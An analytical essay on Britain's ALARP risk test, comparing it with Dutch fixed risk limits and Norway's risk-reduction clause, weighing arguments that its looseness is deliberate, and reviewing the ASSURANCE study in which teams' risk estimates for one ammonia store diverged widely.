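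### From different costs to inconsistency

Industries can apply the ALARP test consistently and still spend different amounts per life saved, because the test sets a maximum rather than a target. Suppose every industry used a disproportion factor (F) of 5 and a value of preventing a fatality (VPF) of £2 million, so that each had to take any measure costing up to £10 million per life saved. Under this rule, a factory with cheap improvements available might spend £200,000 per life saved, while a refinery that had already made its cheap improvements might spend £9 million.

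To prove inconsistency, a critic must show that one company had to take a safety measure while another, facing similar risks under the same duty, could refuse one that cost less per life saved. The closest pair in the table is the Sellafield treatment plants, at perhaps £50 million per life saved, and ATP, which the government rejected at £14 million. But the ALARP test did not govern the Sellafield discharges. The nuclear examples were also chosen by people arguing that the industry spends too much, so they are probably not typical.

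If a critic did find such a pair, the most damaging explanation would be that the companies used different values of F for similar risks. HSE lets duty holders argue for their own value, so the difference would come from the rule's indeterminacy. However, F cannot be inferred from the cost per life alone. A company that spends £10 million per life saved could be using an F of 10 with a VPF of £1 million, an F of 5 with a VPF of £2 million, or no F at all.

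Different VPFs also produce unequal protection, but the regulator can correct them without changing the legal test. HSE did this when it stopped encouraging a higher VPF for railways than for roads. Outsiders can identify this cause in the case of TPWS only because a minister told Parliament which VPF HSE had used. When a company publishes only the total cost and the number of lives saved, outsiders cannot separate the effect of the VPF from that of F.

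Spending more to prevent accidents that people particularly dread or cannot control may not be inconsistent, because these differences matter to them. Surveys of rail passengers found little support for such a premium. High spending does not show that people want one, because officials who feared blame would spend just as much. Evans describes a traditional argument in the rail industry that if a device can prevent a known kind of accident, the railway should install it. Cost is not part of the argument, which is most persuasive when the victims are blameless passengers. Yet, excluding trespassers, collisions and derailments caused only 8% of accidental deaths on British railways in the 2000s, while accidents at level crossings caused 39%.

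This pressure also arises without ALARP. After two crashes in the United States killed 34 people, Congress ordered railways to install a system similar to ATP. The official estimates imply a net cost of about $165 million per life saved. The cost of saving lives also varies across other fields in the United States. *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Cost-Effectiveness* (Tengs et al., 1995) compared 587 measures and found that the median cost per year of life saved was $19,000 for medical measures and $2.8 million for controls on toxic substances. The measures came from many laws and programmes, so the survey does not test ALARP, but it shows that large differences can arise without it.

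Estimation errors are a problem for any method that compares costs with benefits. Two companies could use the same F and VPF and still spend very different amounts per life because one had underestimated its costs. The cost estimate for TPWS, for example, roughly quadrupled. Errors in the risk estimate are harder to detect, because a single disaster can make a sound estimate look wrong, and a bad estimate can go unnoticed for years if no disaster occurs.

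Measures that companies take for other legal reasons are the easiest to identify, and they provide no evidence about whether the ALARP test is consistent. Parliament required TPWS by regulation, which in Evans's view avoided the question of whether it was reasonably practicable. With TPWS and the Sellafield discharges excluded, very few of the high figures come from decisions under the ALARP test.

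Inconsistency between industries is therefore neither proven nor ruled out. Testing for it would require the values of F and the VPF that companies in several industries used for similar risks, but most nuclear companies do not calculate F. Evans also suggests how an indeterminate rule could make the cost per life saved differ between industries. Nobody wants to break safety law, so uncertainty about what it requires encourages managers and lawyers to adopt measures that cost far more than their benefits are worth. If so, the effect should be strongest in industries that can pass the cost on to customers or taxpayers. Fingleton reports that much of the nuclear industry has weak financial incentives to challenge expensive demands.

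These comparisons give little help to the operator of the example plant, whose safety system has a disproportion ratio of 4. An inspector could point out that the railways installed TPWS at a ratio of nearly 9. The operator could reply that Parliament ordered TPWS when it looked much cheaper, and that a highway authority would normally refuse to spend even twice the VPF.

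## How Britain, Norway and the Netherlands differ

Dutch law sets a numerical limit on the risk to people who live near hazardous sites. Norwegian law makes oil companies set their own risk limits, then reduce the risk further unless the cost is "significantly disproportionate". If either approach gives clearer answers than Britain's ALARP test without serious drawbacks, the case against ALARP is stronger.

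### One number with two meanings

In *Tolerable or Acceptable*, the Dutch safety scientist Ben Ale (2005) compared how Britain and the Netherlands regulate major industrial hazards. Both countries use quantitative risk analysis and numerical criteria. But Ale argued that the same numerical criterion can mean different things in the two countries, because its meaning depends on each country's law, history and politics.

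A risk of 1 in a million a year is the lower boundary of Britain's tolerable band, below which inspectors do not usually press for further reductions, but it is normally the highest risk that Dutch law allows at a new home. The 1 in 100,000 risk near the example plant is therefore in the middle of Britain's tolerable band but ten times the Dutch limit.

The figures also differ in legal force. In Britain's common-law system, the binding rule is the general duty to do what is reasonably practicable, and HSE's boundaries are only guidance. A company can be well inside them and still lose a prosecution, because the court has to consider what more it could have done at that site. The Netherlands has written its limit into law, so if an official finds that a site meets it, the question of individual risk is largely settled.

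Engineers who borrow HSE's figures can easily overlook this difference. Hartford, in *Tolerability of Risk and ALARP*, notes that dam owners in several common-law countries cite HSE's approach as a cornerstone of their practice. HSE developed that approach to meet its own statutory duties.

Despite their legal differences, Ale found that Britain and the Netherlands had very similar land use and levels of risk, and called this surprising. One possible reason is that HSE's advice against new housing close to chemical sites has some of the same effect as the Dutch limit. Companies that operate in both countries may also build to the same engineering standards. The finding weakens any claim that ALARP leaves people much less safe than a fixed limit would. But the finding concerns overall results, so a particular safety system could still be compulsory in one country and optional in the other.

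### The Dutch limit

The Dutch rules have been part of the Environment and Planning Act since January 2024. Overheid.nl's *Besluit kwaliteit leefomgeving*, the decree that contains the details, defines "location-specific risk" as the chance that an accident at a site kills an unprotected person who is always at a given spot outside its boundary. A municipality's land-use plan must keep this risk to at most 1 in a million a year at homes and other vulnerable buildings.

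For less vulnerable buildings, such as sports halls, the municipality must take the figure of 1 in a million into account but can depart from it for good reasons. The decree also allows a risk of up to 1 in 100,000 at a home for at most three years, if the site meets the normal limit afterwards. This exception does not cover hospitals, primary schools or other buildings whose users cannot get themselves to safety.

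Dutch law also removes much of the analyst's freedom in calculating the risk. For some activities the decree lists a fixed distance, and a planner only has to measure from the hazard to the front of the house. For others, an analyst calculates it. Landelijk Platform Veilige Leefomgeving's *Veranderingen externe veiligheidsbeleid* (2020), a guide for local officials, explains that regulations and manuals prescribe how to choose the accident scenarios and model the risk. Two consultants who follow them should get nearly the same answer, but both could be wrong if the prescribed model contains an error.

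The limit is the same however much it costs to meet. Suppose a company could reduce the risk to the example plant's 400 neighbours from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million by moving its tanks. Over 25 years this would prevent 0.09 deaths. If the move cost £10 million, the company would spend £111 million per life saved, more than 50 times the VPF. At a site with spare land, the same move might cost £100,000, or £1.1 million per life saved. A fixed limit can therefore be determinate and still produce the uneven spending that critics of ALARP complain about.

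The Dutch limit also has little effect on risks that are already below it. If each neighbour's risk were 1 in 2 million, a £4,000 measure that halved it for 25 years would have a disproportion ratio of 0.8. The Dutch limit would not require this measure, but British law would, although an inspector might not press for it.

Other Dutch rules partly fill this gap. Dutch policy is still to limit risks at the source as far as possible, according to a government paper published by the upper house of parliament (Eerste Kamer, 2025). European law also requires the operators of major chemical sites to take "all measures necessary" to prevent major accidents. Britain's regulations use the same phrase, which HSE interprets as ALARP. So a Dutch operator cannot always ignore a cheap improvement, but this part of the law is no more precise than the British duty.

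The limit also protects only people outside the site. The Dutch ministry of social affairs was considering risk criteria for workers when it commissioned Rimington, McQuaid and Trbojevic (2003) to report on British experience.

### Dutch rules on large accidents

The Dutch criterion for societal risk, which they call group risk, has never been a binding limit. Until 2024 it was a guide value. For hazardous sites, this was 1 in 100,000 a year for accidents killing ten or more people and 1 in 10 million a year for accidents killing 100 or more, so accidents with ten times as many deaths had to be 100 times less likely. An authority could approve a site that exceeded these figures but, as Omgevingsweb explains, had to justify its decision.

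For 400 deaths, the Dutch guide value is 1 in 160 million a year. Under HSE's criterion, extended in proportion to the number of deaths, such an accident is intolerable only above 1 in 40,000 a year, a frequency 4,000 times as high. This comparison exaggerates the practical difference, because the Dutch figure was a starting point for discussion, while the British one is the limit of what HSE would normally allow. The comparison illustrates Ale's warning about reading criteria without their legal context.

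The new Act relies even less on numbers. It introduced "attention areas" around hazardous sites, where a fire, explosion or toxic cloud could kill people indoors. Within these areas, the municipality must take into account the chance that an accident kills ten or more people. It can satisfy the decree by keeping buildings out, limiting the number of people there or ensuring that measures protect them. The decree does not specify how much protection is enough. NIPV's *Impact van de Omgevingswet op externe veiligheid* (2020) confirms that the law no longer prescribes the old graph of accident frequency against deaths, although an authority can still ask for the calculation.

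The Landelijk Platform Veilige Leefomgeving gives two reasons for the change. An evaluation had found that the graph meant little to officials and residents. Planners had also used the assessment mainly to check finished plans, so they discussed safety improvements too late or too little.

Local authorities can still add their own numerical value. Provincie Zuid-Holland, which includes the port of Rotterdam, wrote the guide value into its policy rules under the new Act. Identical plants in different provinces could therefore face different tests for the same type of accident. The Dutch system is determinate about individual risk but leaves the risk of large accidents to local judgement.

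### The Norwegian clause

The Norwegian clause closest to ALARP is *§ 11 Risk reduction principles*, published by Havtil, the country's offshore safety regulator, and last changed in 2011. It first requires companies to meet the safety regulations and their own acceptance criteria, or risk limits, for major accidents and environmental damage. According to Havtil's guidance, they must do this regardless of cost.

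Companies must then reduce the risk further by choosing whichever solutions work best overall, unless the cost would be "significantly disproportionate" to the reduction in risk. Neither the clause nor the guidance puts a figure on "significantly". The guidance also describes the duty as reducing risk where possible "without unreasonable cost or drawback", which sounds less demanding. British lawyers have the same difficulty with "gross" and "reasonably practicable".

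If a company in Norway does not know enough about how a solution would affect health, safety or the environment, it must choose solutions that reduce the uncertainty. The guidance calls this the precautionary principle, and the British statute has no direct counterpart. The rule gives a company a reason to prefer a well-understood design to a novel one with a slightly lower estimated risk, but it does not specify how much more the company should pay for the well-understood design.

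Norway also differs from Britain and the Netherlands in letting companies set their own limits. The main objection, made in *Why risk acceptance criteria need to be defined by the authorities* (2012), is that a company does not bear all the losses an accident causes, so it has reason to choose a looser limit than the public would want. Section 11 may strengthen that incentive, because a company that adopts a strict limit must meet it whatever the cost.

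A different criticism is that limits discourage people from looking for improvements. An engineer whose estimate comes out just below the limit may feel free to stop, even when a cheap improvement is available. Aven and Vinnem (2005), in *On the use of risk acceptance criteria in the offshore oil and gas industry*, report that Norwegian companies had used such criteria for more than 20 years and commonly believed that risk analysis was meaningless without them. ALARP also applied in Norway, but the criteria played a more active part than in Britain. Aven and Vinnem would rather let cost-effectiveness, in a broad sense, guide decisions than start from predefined limits.

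This is a criticism of practice, since section 11 plainly requires companies to go further. The Dutch experience with group risk gives it some support, because a numerical check seems to have displaced discussion of improvements there too. But without the limits, the requirement would depend entirely on how "significantly" is interpreted, and a company that now has to meet a fixed figure could instead argue about cost from the start.

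### The example plant in each country

Suppose someone proposes to build the example plant in each of the three countries. Section 11 would apply in Norway only if the plant were an onshore petroleum facility. The system costs £400,000, has a disproportion ratio of 4, and would reduce each neighbour's risk from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 200,000.

| Country | Must the operator install the system? | Who has to prove what? | Facts that would change the answer |
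|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Yes if F is above 4, but the law does not fix F | In a prosecution, the operator must prove that doing more was not reasonably practicable | The cost of the system, the plant's remaining life, a relevant good practice, or whether one accident could kill all 400 people |
| Netherlands | The system alone is not enough, because the risk would still be five times the limit | The applicant submits the calculation and the authority checks it against the limit | The distance to the homes, or other measures that bring the risk down to 1 in a million |
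| Norway | Yes if the company's own limit requires it; otherwise it depends on "significantly" | The company must assess the cost, but section 11 does not assign a burden of proof | The company's own limit, the cost of the system, or gaps in knowledge about its effects |

Rimington and colleagues explain that in Britain the operator has to prove its case on the balance of probabilities, which means showing that the cost was more likely than not grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The operator could prove that the cost was four times the benefit and still not know whether that counts as grossly disproportionate.

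The Dutch answer is much clearer and does not depend on the cost of the system. The municipality could not permit the plant beside these homes in the long term, with or without the system. It might allow the operator up to three years to reduce the risk by 90%. Even this temporary exception is doubtful, because the Dutch calculation assumes an unprotected person. If the British estimate allowed for the shelter that houses give, the Dutch figure would be above 1 in 100,000 and the exception would not apply.

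Applicants for planning permission have to submit the calculated distances at which the risk falls to 1 in a million, 1 in 10 million and 1 in 100 million, along with the computer files behind them. NIPV lists these among the minimum requirements. Officials can therefore check the calculations without first agreeing on what counts as a reasonable sacrifice.

In Norway, the answer could depend on who owns the plant, so people facing the same risk could be entitled to different protection. If the company's limit for neighbours were 1 in 10,000, the plant would already meet it, and the company could argue that a ratio of 4 was significantly disproportionate. If the limit were 1 in 200,000, the company would have to install the system or find another way to halve the risk.

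A fixed limit would be harder to apply to an existing plant, since the homes and tanks are already there. In *Living with legacy risk*, Ale, Hartford and Slater discuss installations whose potential for failure is discovered long after they were built, when removing the hazard may be impossible. A limit can establish that such a site is too dangerous without determining what to do about it, whereas ALARP at least directs the owner to the next worthwhile improvement.

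### Whether ALARP is cost-benefit analysis

A rule can leave out cost only if someone has already decided how much cost to impose. When Dutch legislators chose a risk limit of 1 in a million instead of 1 in 100,000, they accepted that some sites would spend large sums to save very few lives. They made this trade-off once for every site, without having to put a price on the lives saved.

Ale, Hartford and Slater (2015), in *ALARP and CBA all in the same game*, treat ALARP and cost-benefit analysis as closely related ways of making the same kind of decision. A good argument for this is that if the example plant's operator refuses the system after a purely qualitative discussion, it has still declined to prevent deaths at £8 million each, even if nobody calculated that figure. On this view, disputes about how to value a life, and about whose money to weigh against whose safety, are also disputes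 about ALARP.

One reply is that HSE does not let a cost-benefit analysis override good practice. If an accepted control had a disproportion ratio of 20, an ordinary cost-benefit analysis would justify removing it, but HSE would expect the company to keep it.

The reply describes British law accurately, because ALARP contains rules that cost-benefit analysis does not. It is less convincing where no good practice exists, because the operator's only defence there is that the sacrifice is too large for the risk it would remove. That defence compares costs and benefits, even if no one puts numbers on them. The Norwegian clause also applies fixed requirements first and settles the rest by comparing cost with risk reduction.

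### Defective rule or national choice

The Netherlands would reject a plant that Britain might allow because the two countries use different rules, so the difference does not prove that ALARP is inconsistent. The Dutch may reasonably prefer to guarantee every household the same minimum protection, even if some of the money would save more lives elsewhere, and the British may reasonably prefer to consider the cost at each site, without either being mistaken about risk.

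National choice is a weaker defence against the charge that ALARP is indeterminate. The Dutch limit shows that a legislature can write a rule on individual risk that gives nearly everyone the same answer. Britain could write one too, so safety law does not have to leave F uncertain. But a Dutch-style limit would require some companies to spend enormous sums per life saved, and would make it easier for companies already below the limit to refuse cheap improvements. Norway's experience suggests that replacing "gross" with a similar adjective would achieve little.

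The European Commission took Britain to the Court of Justice over the phrase "so far as is reasonably practicable", which it claimed breached the European directive on safety at work. ETUI-REHS, a trade-union research institute, argued that the phrase left British courts to define the employer's duty, and that their decisions had departed from the directive. In 2007 the Court of Justice dismissed the case because the Commission had not proved the breach. Britain could therefore keep its test, but the court did not have to decide how large the disproportion between a precaution's burden and its benefit must be to excuse an employer.

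## The defence that the looseness is deliberate

Defenders of "reasonably practicable" can accept that it gives no ready-made answer for each plant and argue that Parliament was right to leave the answer open. The phrase sets a standard, like the duty to drive with due care, where a court decides what the duty required after hearing about the road, the weather and the traffic. A speed limit of 30 miles an hour is instead a rule, because drivers can know in advance exactly what it forbids.

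### Why a legislature might choose a standard

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave a classic reason for leaving legal standards loose in *The Concept of Law* (1961). General legal words have what Hart called an "open texture", meaning that they fit some cases clearly and leave others in doubt. Lawmakers cannot foresee every combination of facts, and until an unexpected case arises they have not decided which of their aims should give way. If they fix the answer before then, they will get some cases wrong.

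Louis Kaplow's *Rules versus Standards* (1992) argues that a rule takes more work to write than a standard but less to apply, because everyone covered by a standard has to work out what it means. A rule is therefore the better choice when the same situation comes up many times. According to ONR's *Risk-informed regulatory decision-making* (2024), inspectors base most decisions about transporting radioactive material on defined standards and requirements, and use the ALARP framework mainly for nuclear sites. This roughly fits Kaplow's argument, since thousands of packages may make much the same journey, while a nuclear site may contain the only plant of its kind.

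ONR also defends the open duty because it makes the operator responsible for safety. It says a regulator that writes design rules instead "takes some of that responsibility away from the dutyholder". An operator that had followed the rules could blame them for an accident, even if its own engineers had known about the danger.

A standard also keeps up with technology. If the price of the example plant's safety system fell from £400,000 to £90,000, its disproportion ratio would fall from 4 to 0.9. The operator would then have to install it, and no new legislation would be needed. A standard also sets no fixed limit at which engineers can stop reducing risk.

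These are good reasons to let the operator work out the costs and risks at its own plant, but weaker reasons to leave F open. The operator knows more than Parliament about its tanks, but it has no special knowledge of how heavily its neighbours' safety should weigh against its own costs. Parliament could fix F at 5 and leave everything else to the operator, and the duty would still adapt when prices fell.

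A defender could reply that if F were published, operators would do only the minimum it required. An operator who knew that F was 5 could avoid the duty to install the £400,000 system by inflating its cost estimate to more than £500,000. While F is uncertain, the operator cannot know how much exaggeration would be enough. This is an advantage, although inspectors can check a cost estimate against suppliers' prices more easily than they can check a judgement about what is "gross".

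### How practice narrows the answer

Most operators never have to choose an F, because relevant good practice usually determines what they must do, as the UK government notes in its principles for the nuclear industry. For a familiar hazard, good practice turns the standard into something close to a rule. The government also asks companies and regulators to consider previous decisions, so that they do not have to start from first principles each time.

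ONR published a policy, *Using relevant good practice in regulatory judgement*, in September 2026. According to a summary reproduced with Wangmo's article, relevant good practice is a regulator's concept that the law does not prescribe. Inspectors may look for it in approved codes and published guidance, but also in the wider industry, other countries and non-nuclear sectors.

More sources of precedent could make the answer easier or harder to predict. In the dispute over the Japanese-designed reactor's fuel pool, inspectors relied on a lifting limit from Sizewell B. A designer in that position could now cite international practice in reply, but an inspector could also cite a stricter precedent from abroad or from the chemical industry. The two sides would then have to agree on which precedent is more relevant before either precedent could settle the dispute.

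ONR's enforcement guidance helps a little by having inspectors consider how much authority a standard has, the level of risk and the company's circumstances. ONR describes the guidance as a framework for consistent decisions and "not a mechanistic decision-making tool". Inspectors should also ask what a reasonable person would expect of ONR, and whether they could justify the decision at a public inquiry. If inspectors still disagree, ONR has a formal procedure, listed in its *Compliance inspection operational experience guidance* as "Resolving Differences of Regulatory Opinion".

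Companies also learn from one another and from their own history. Established nuclear operators tend to base their methods on safety cases that the regulator has already approved. This makes their future dealings with the regulator more predictable, but a newcomer has no previously approved cases of its own.

Prosecution is the last resort, and it narrows the answer less than one might expect. In England and Wales, a prosecution requires a realistic prospect of conviction and must be in the public interest. Prosecutors therefore have good reason to avoid doubtful cases, which are the ones that could show where "gross" begins. An operator who refused a measure with a ratio of 0.5 would be in obvious danger of conviction, but one who refused a measure with a ratio of 4 might never be prosecuted, and the courts would then never rule on the point.

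### Objections to relying on good practice

A company with a new kind of plant gets the least help from this system, because little or no good practice exists for such a plant. The company may have to spend heavily on a design before learning what the regulator will accept. ONR's *Government, regulators and industry unite on new efficient regulatory principles* (2026) recommends "early and regular engagement" to avoid surprises. That should make the outcome more predictable for the company, but people who live near the plant do not take part in those conversations.

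The regulator's closeness to the industry has already drawn criticism. In November 2026 ONR's chief executive, Mike Finnerty, signed a letter to the chancellor on behalf of a new forum of nuclear chief executives. World Nuclear News reported that ONR had told ministers the forum would tackle behaviour that causes unnecessary delay. Pashby (2026), in *Former nuclear chief inspector ‘uncomfortable’ with letter sent to chancellor*, quotes a former chief inspector who did not believe that a regulator could have "a shared purpose with the industry that it is regulating".

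The letter concerned regulatory reform, so it isn't evidence that ONR has been lenient with any particular plant. But the objection matters more under a standard than under a rule. If the law set a numerical limit, residents could hire an expert to check whether the plant met it. Under a standard, they have to trust the inspector's judgement, which is harder if the inspector's employer appears to speak for the industry.

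Another objection is that good practice can ratchet up costs. Suppose several large companies install the £400,000 system, and the regulator comes to regard it as relevant good practice. A smaller plant has only 40 neighbours, each facing the same risk as the residents near the example plant. The system would prevent only £10,000 worth of harm there, so it would cost 40 times its benefit. Yet the operator could not use that calculation to justify a less effective control.

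HSE's rule that a common practice is not automatically good practice gives some protection. ONR's description gives less, because it defines relevant good practice as methods, standards or approaches that the industry widely accepts as effective, and a practice can be effective whatever it costs. A practice may also have become established when it was cheaper, or when the people who chose it had different concerns. Later companies then follow it without having the same reasons.

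Safety cases have also become longer and more complex, according to ONR's summary of the nuclear taskforce's findings in Innovation News Network's *Reforming nuclear regulation* (2026), which adds that "a tendency towards caution had taken hold". ONR's *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication* (2026) announced that a single guide would replace two older ones, partly so that companies would stop producing safety cases mainly to satisfy the regulator. The longer documents suggest that companies unsure of what is enough tend to supply more, though they do not prove that companies install too many safety measures.

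### Miller's well-reasoned argument

The engineer Keith Miller defends relying on judgement rather than calculation. In *Constructing a Legally Sound Demonstration of ALARP*, Miller (2019) contends that only a "well-reasoned argument" can show that a company has met its duty. Miller distinguishes statistics, which come from many similar events, from predictions about rare ones. Road deaths are common enough for statistics, but explosions at a particular type of chemical plant are too rare, so Miller regards a calculated frequency for them as guesswork.

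To make a well-reasoned argument, a company first identifies the foreseeable hazards and their consequences. It then shows that it has removed or reduced each hazard where it can, and that its barriers work against the particular sequences of events that could cause an accident. It also has to show that the barriers are independent, because two alarms that rely on the same badly trained technician may fail together. It must adopt every remaining control unless the cost is greatly disproportionate, judged by logic and by what society expects.

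Miller describes four cases in which this method justified departing from accepted good practice offshore. In one, the accepted practice was to shut down a gas platform whenever its fire-fighting system failed. Miller found that the system could not stop a fire from spreading and would produce large amounts of superheated steam. Maintaining it also exposed technicians to the risk of helicopter flights. In another, Miller rejected extra radar for detecting ships because splitting the task between two groups could leave each relying on the other. These cases are a partial answer to the ratchet objection, since a company with a good enough argument can depart from an established practice.

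The legal part of Miller's case is weaker. Miller points out that safety law does not generally require companies to quantify risk, and that the only regulations that did, those for offshore work, no longer do. Courts dealing with smaller accidents have paid more attention to foreseeability and good practice than to probabilities. Miller also argues that the Royal Statistical Society's guides for judges and lawyers have made complex risk calculations inadmissible, but a learned society's guidance does not bind a court. Miller acknowledges that major accidents have been too rare to produce much precedent, and that no court has tested the probabilistic methods. For the same reason, nobody can be sure how a court would treat a well-reasoned argument after a disaster.

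*Edwards* partly supports Miller, because the Coal Board lost after failing to compare risk and sacrifice at all. Lord Justice Asquith called for a "computation", but Miller suggests that later readers misunderstood the word, which Asquith used before there were commercial computers.

To reject the £400,000 system, the operator of the example plant would have to argue that it was too expensive. The operator could not call it ineffective, because it would halve the risk. Miller thinks a cost-benefit ratio would have to be "many orders of magnitude" before anyone could rely on it, so a ratio of 4 would not excuse the operator. Miller also questions whether a ratio of 3.1, the figure used against automatic train protection before the Ladbroke Grove crash, was high enough.

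This gives a clear answer for the example plant, but only by moving the uncertainty to higher costs. Miller's example of an obviously unreasonable measure is burying a nuclear power station deep enough to make it safe. If the system cost £100 million, its ratio would be 1,000 and its implied cost per life saved would be £2 billion. Most people would probably excuse the operator from installing it at that price. The answer changes somewhere between £400,000 and £100 million, and Miller's method is no more help than the word "gross" in finding where.

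### Replacing the standard with strict responsibility

The European Commission objected that the British clause was too weak, not that it was vague. A 1989 directive made employers responsible for workers' safety "in every aspect related to the work". The European Court of Justice's *Commission of the European Communities v United Kingdom* (2007) records the Commission's argument that an employer should be responsible for any harmful event at work, except in unforeseeable or exceptional circumstances. The Commission thought that the British defence of gross disproportion let employers weigh safety against cost, contrary to the directive's preamble.

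The UK government replied that its law was strict because employers were automatically guilty of a crime unless they could prove a narrow defence, and courts ignored employers' finances when judging that defence. It argued that criminal penalties deterred employers more than damages, which insurers could pay. It added that Britain had long had one of the lowest numbers of workplace accidents in the European Union.

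The Court first held that the directive did not require no-fault liability, which would make employers responsible for accidents they could not reasonably have prevented. The Commission had pointed out that Britain and Ireland asked for a "reasonably practicable" clause when the directive was being drafted and did not get one, but the Court did not think this refusal implied no-fault liability.

The Court then asked whether the clause reduced the employer's duty to take precautions. The Commission had conceded that the directive did not demand a risk-free workplace, and that an employer might find some risks too small to need any precaution. The Court found that the Commission had not explained clearly enough what the duty required, so it had not shown that British law fell short.

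The Health and Safety Executive's announcement that day, *European Court supports UK safety laws* (2007), presented the ruling as upholding a key element of British law. This slightly overstates the ruling, since the Court found only that the Commission had failed to prove its case. McDonald's *Being reasonable* (2007) describes the result more exactly and warns that the matter might not end there. The Court's adviser, Advocate General Paolo Mengozzi, had gone further in January and considered that the British requirement did not infringe European law, according to Agence Europe's *Commission's arguments against United Kingdom on health and safety at work* (2007).

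The case supports the defence in one respect. The Commission wanted to remove the words "reasonably practicable", but it could not say precisely which precautions employers would then have to take. No-fault liability would have established who was responsible after an accident, but not what to install beforehand. It might even have reduced safety. If the example plant's operator had to pay £2 million for every death, whatever precautions it had taken, installing the £400,000 system would save it an average of £100,000 in compensation. An operator interested only in money would therefore not install the system, and would pay compensation for any deaths instead.

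### Replacing the standard with dose limits

In July 2026 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission proposed dropping its requirement to keep radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA) and relying on dose limits instead. ONR regards ALARA and ALARP as essentially the same test, so the proposal shows what Britain might gain or lose by giving up ALARP.

A fixed dose limit would give companies certainty, because they could measure their workers' doses and show that they were below the limit without arguing about what is reasonable. Inspectors could no longer demand a costly change just to reduce a dose that was already tiny. Under a limit of 1 mSv, for example, nobody could require the Japanese-designed reactor's air filters for their effect on routine doses unless those doses were almost exactly at the limit.

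If a fixed limit replaced ALARP, companies would no longer have to make cheap improvements below that limit. American rules allow a worker to receive 50 mSv a year. At a 5% risk of death per sievert, that is a risk of 1 in 400, which is 2.5 times the level HSE regards as intolerable for workers. Suppose ten technicians each receive 20 mSv a year, and a £5,000 shield would halve their doses for ten years. The shield would prevent 0.05 deaths, a benefit worth £100,000, so its ratio of cost to benefit is 0.05. Any version of ALARP would require the shield, but a company bound only by the 50 mSv limit could refuse to install it.

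A lower limit would reduce this loss but, like the Dutch one, could cost some companies large sums. The certainty would also be harder to reproduce for other hazards. A badge can record a technician's radiation dose, but no instrument can measure the chance that a chemical tank will explode. Compliance with a limit on accident risk would depend on an analyst's estimate, unless the law also prescribed how to calculate the risk, as Dutch law does.

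### Whether trained assessors agree

Those who defend the looseness as deliberate need to show that trained assessors still reach similar answers, or that their disagreements do no harm. The published evidence on agreement is mostly unfavourable. Miller cites a controlled 2002 study by Lauridsen and colleagues in which consultants' predictions of risk differed by a factor of 10,000. If the estimate for the example plant lay in the middle of such a range, its ratio of 4 could be anything from 0.04 to 400.

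That study concerned estimates of risk, not judgements of gross disproportion, and assessors who rely on good practice may not need such estimates. But many companies use risk matrices, grids on which a team rates how likely and how severe an accident would be. Miller finds that these ratings are barely repeatable, because words such as "unlikely" mean different things to different people and teams are often unclear about what they are rating.

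Regulators have recognised some of the problem. A UK government review supported ONR's efforts to deal with "consistency and proportionality challenges". ONR has also set up a policy team and run workshops to correct misunderstandings about relevant good practice among both inspectors and companies. These efforts may bring inspectors closer to agreement, but the need for them suggests that inspectors do not yet agree.

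The evidence that disagreement does no harm is indirect. Britain's low accident numbers, and Ale's finding that British and Dutch risks are similar, suggest that the British system works reasonably well on average. But an average can hide unequal treatment. Suppose inspectors require the £400,000 system at one plant but not at an identical one. Over 25 years, the first plant would kill an average of 0.05 residents and the second 0.1. Probably neither would kill anyone, and nobody could tell from the accident record that one group of neighbours had faced twice the risk.

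A regulator could test agreement by giving the same file to several teams working separately and comparing the measures they would require. It would need to choose cases without clear good practice and with ratios between about 2 and 10, because almost everyone would agree about the rest. If the teams agreed, they would in effect be using a common threshold, which the regulator could publish. The main reason to keep it secret would be fear that operators would adjust their figures to fit. If the teams disagreed, what the operator had to install would depend on which team assessed its file.

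## Expected values when the risk estimate is unreliable

An analyst applying HSE's formula to the example plant has to enter a single number for the deaths the safety system would prevent. The example uses 0.05, which follows from a risk to each neighbour of 1 in 100,000 a year. Nobody can measure a risk that small by watching one plant, so analysts calculate it from estimates of how often tanks and pipes fail, how far the chemical would spread and how many people it would kill. Another team could easily arrive at a different figure.

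### Seven teams and one ammonia store

Between 1998 and 2001, a European project called ASSURANCE had seven teams analyse the same plant, a large ammonia store that supplied a fertiliser works. *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) reports the results. The teams included research institutes, a university and HSE's major hazards unit. They had the same documents, visited the site together and shared a list of questions and answers. Each team identified and analysed hazards in its own way, and also assessed a common set of accidents.

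Six teams estimated how often each accident would happen. The seventh only counted how many independent things would have to go wrong. When the six compared their figures, they found that some had made different assumptions about basic facts, such as the length of a pipe, so they agreed on common assumptions and calculated the frequencies again.

| Accident | Highest estimate divided by lowest, at first | After agreeing on basic facts |
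|---|---|---|
| A 10-inch pipe breaks | 20,000 | 6 |
| A pressurised tank bursts | 26 | 33 |
| A ship's unloading connection fails | 1,400 | 615 |
| A truck's tank bursts | 150 | 3,100 |
| A truck's unloading connection fails | 25,000 | 14,000 |

For the 10-inch pipe, most of the disagreement disappeared. The teams had assumed lengths from 10 to 900 metres, and one had assumed the pipe was used only 20 hours a year. Anyone at the plant could have corrected these assumptions. For the truck's tank, the spread of estimates grew because one team raised its estimate by a factor of more than 600.

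Judgement can dominate a risk calculation, as it did in one team's estimate for the truck's unloading connection. The team divided the failure into four causes, including the truck moving by accident and someone connecting it badly. It found data for only one cause and guessed the other three, which made up most of its total. Without that team's estimate, the highest estimate would be 40 times the lowest.

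The teams also disagreed about how far the ammonia would spread. For a pressurised tank bursting in unfavourable weather, their estimates of the distance at which the gas would kill 1% of people ranged from 570 to 3,800 metres. For the refrigerated tank, some teams took "catastrophic rupture" to mean that the whole contents escaped at once. Others assumed that the outer concrete wall would hold the liquid, and one assumed a hole in 40% of the roof.

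These differences partly cancelled out in the total risk. The factor of 10,000 that Miller quotes from the exercise fits the worst disagreements about single accidents better than the teams' results for the whole plant. Five teams produced comparable maps of the risk to individuals. If their risk contours were circles, one team would put the risk at a house 1 kilometre away above 1 in 100,000 a year, two would put it between that and 1 in a million, and two would put it below 1 in a million. HSE would normally expect an ALARP argument if it used any of the first three estimates, but would not usually press for one if it used either of the other two.

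The teams could visit the plant only once and had little help from its staff, who would normally take part in such an analysis. These limits probably increased the spread. The teams that estimated frequencies agreed fairly well on which accidents were most and least likely, so their methods may be more reliable for deciding which hazard to deal with first. But even a correct ranking does not provide the absolute number of deaths that the formula needs.

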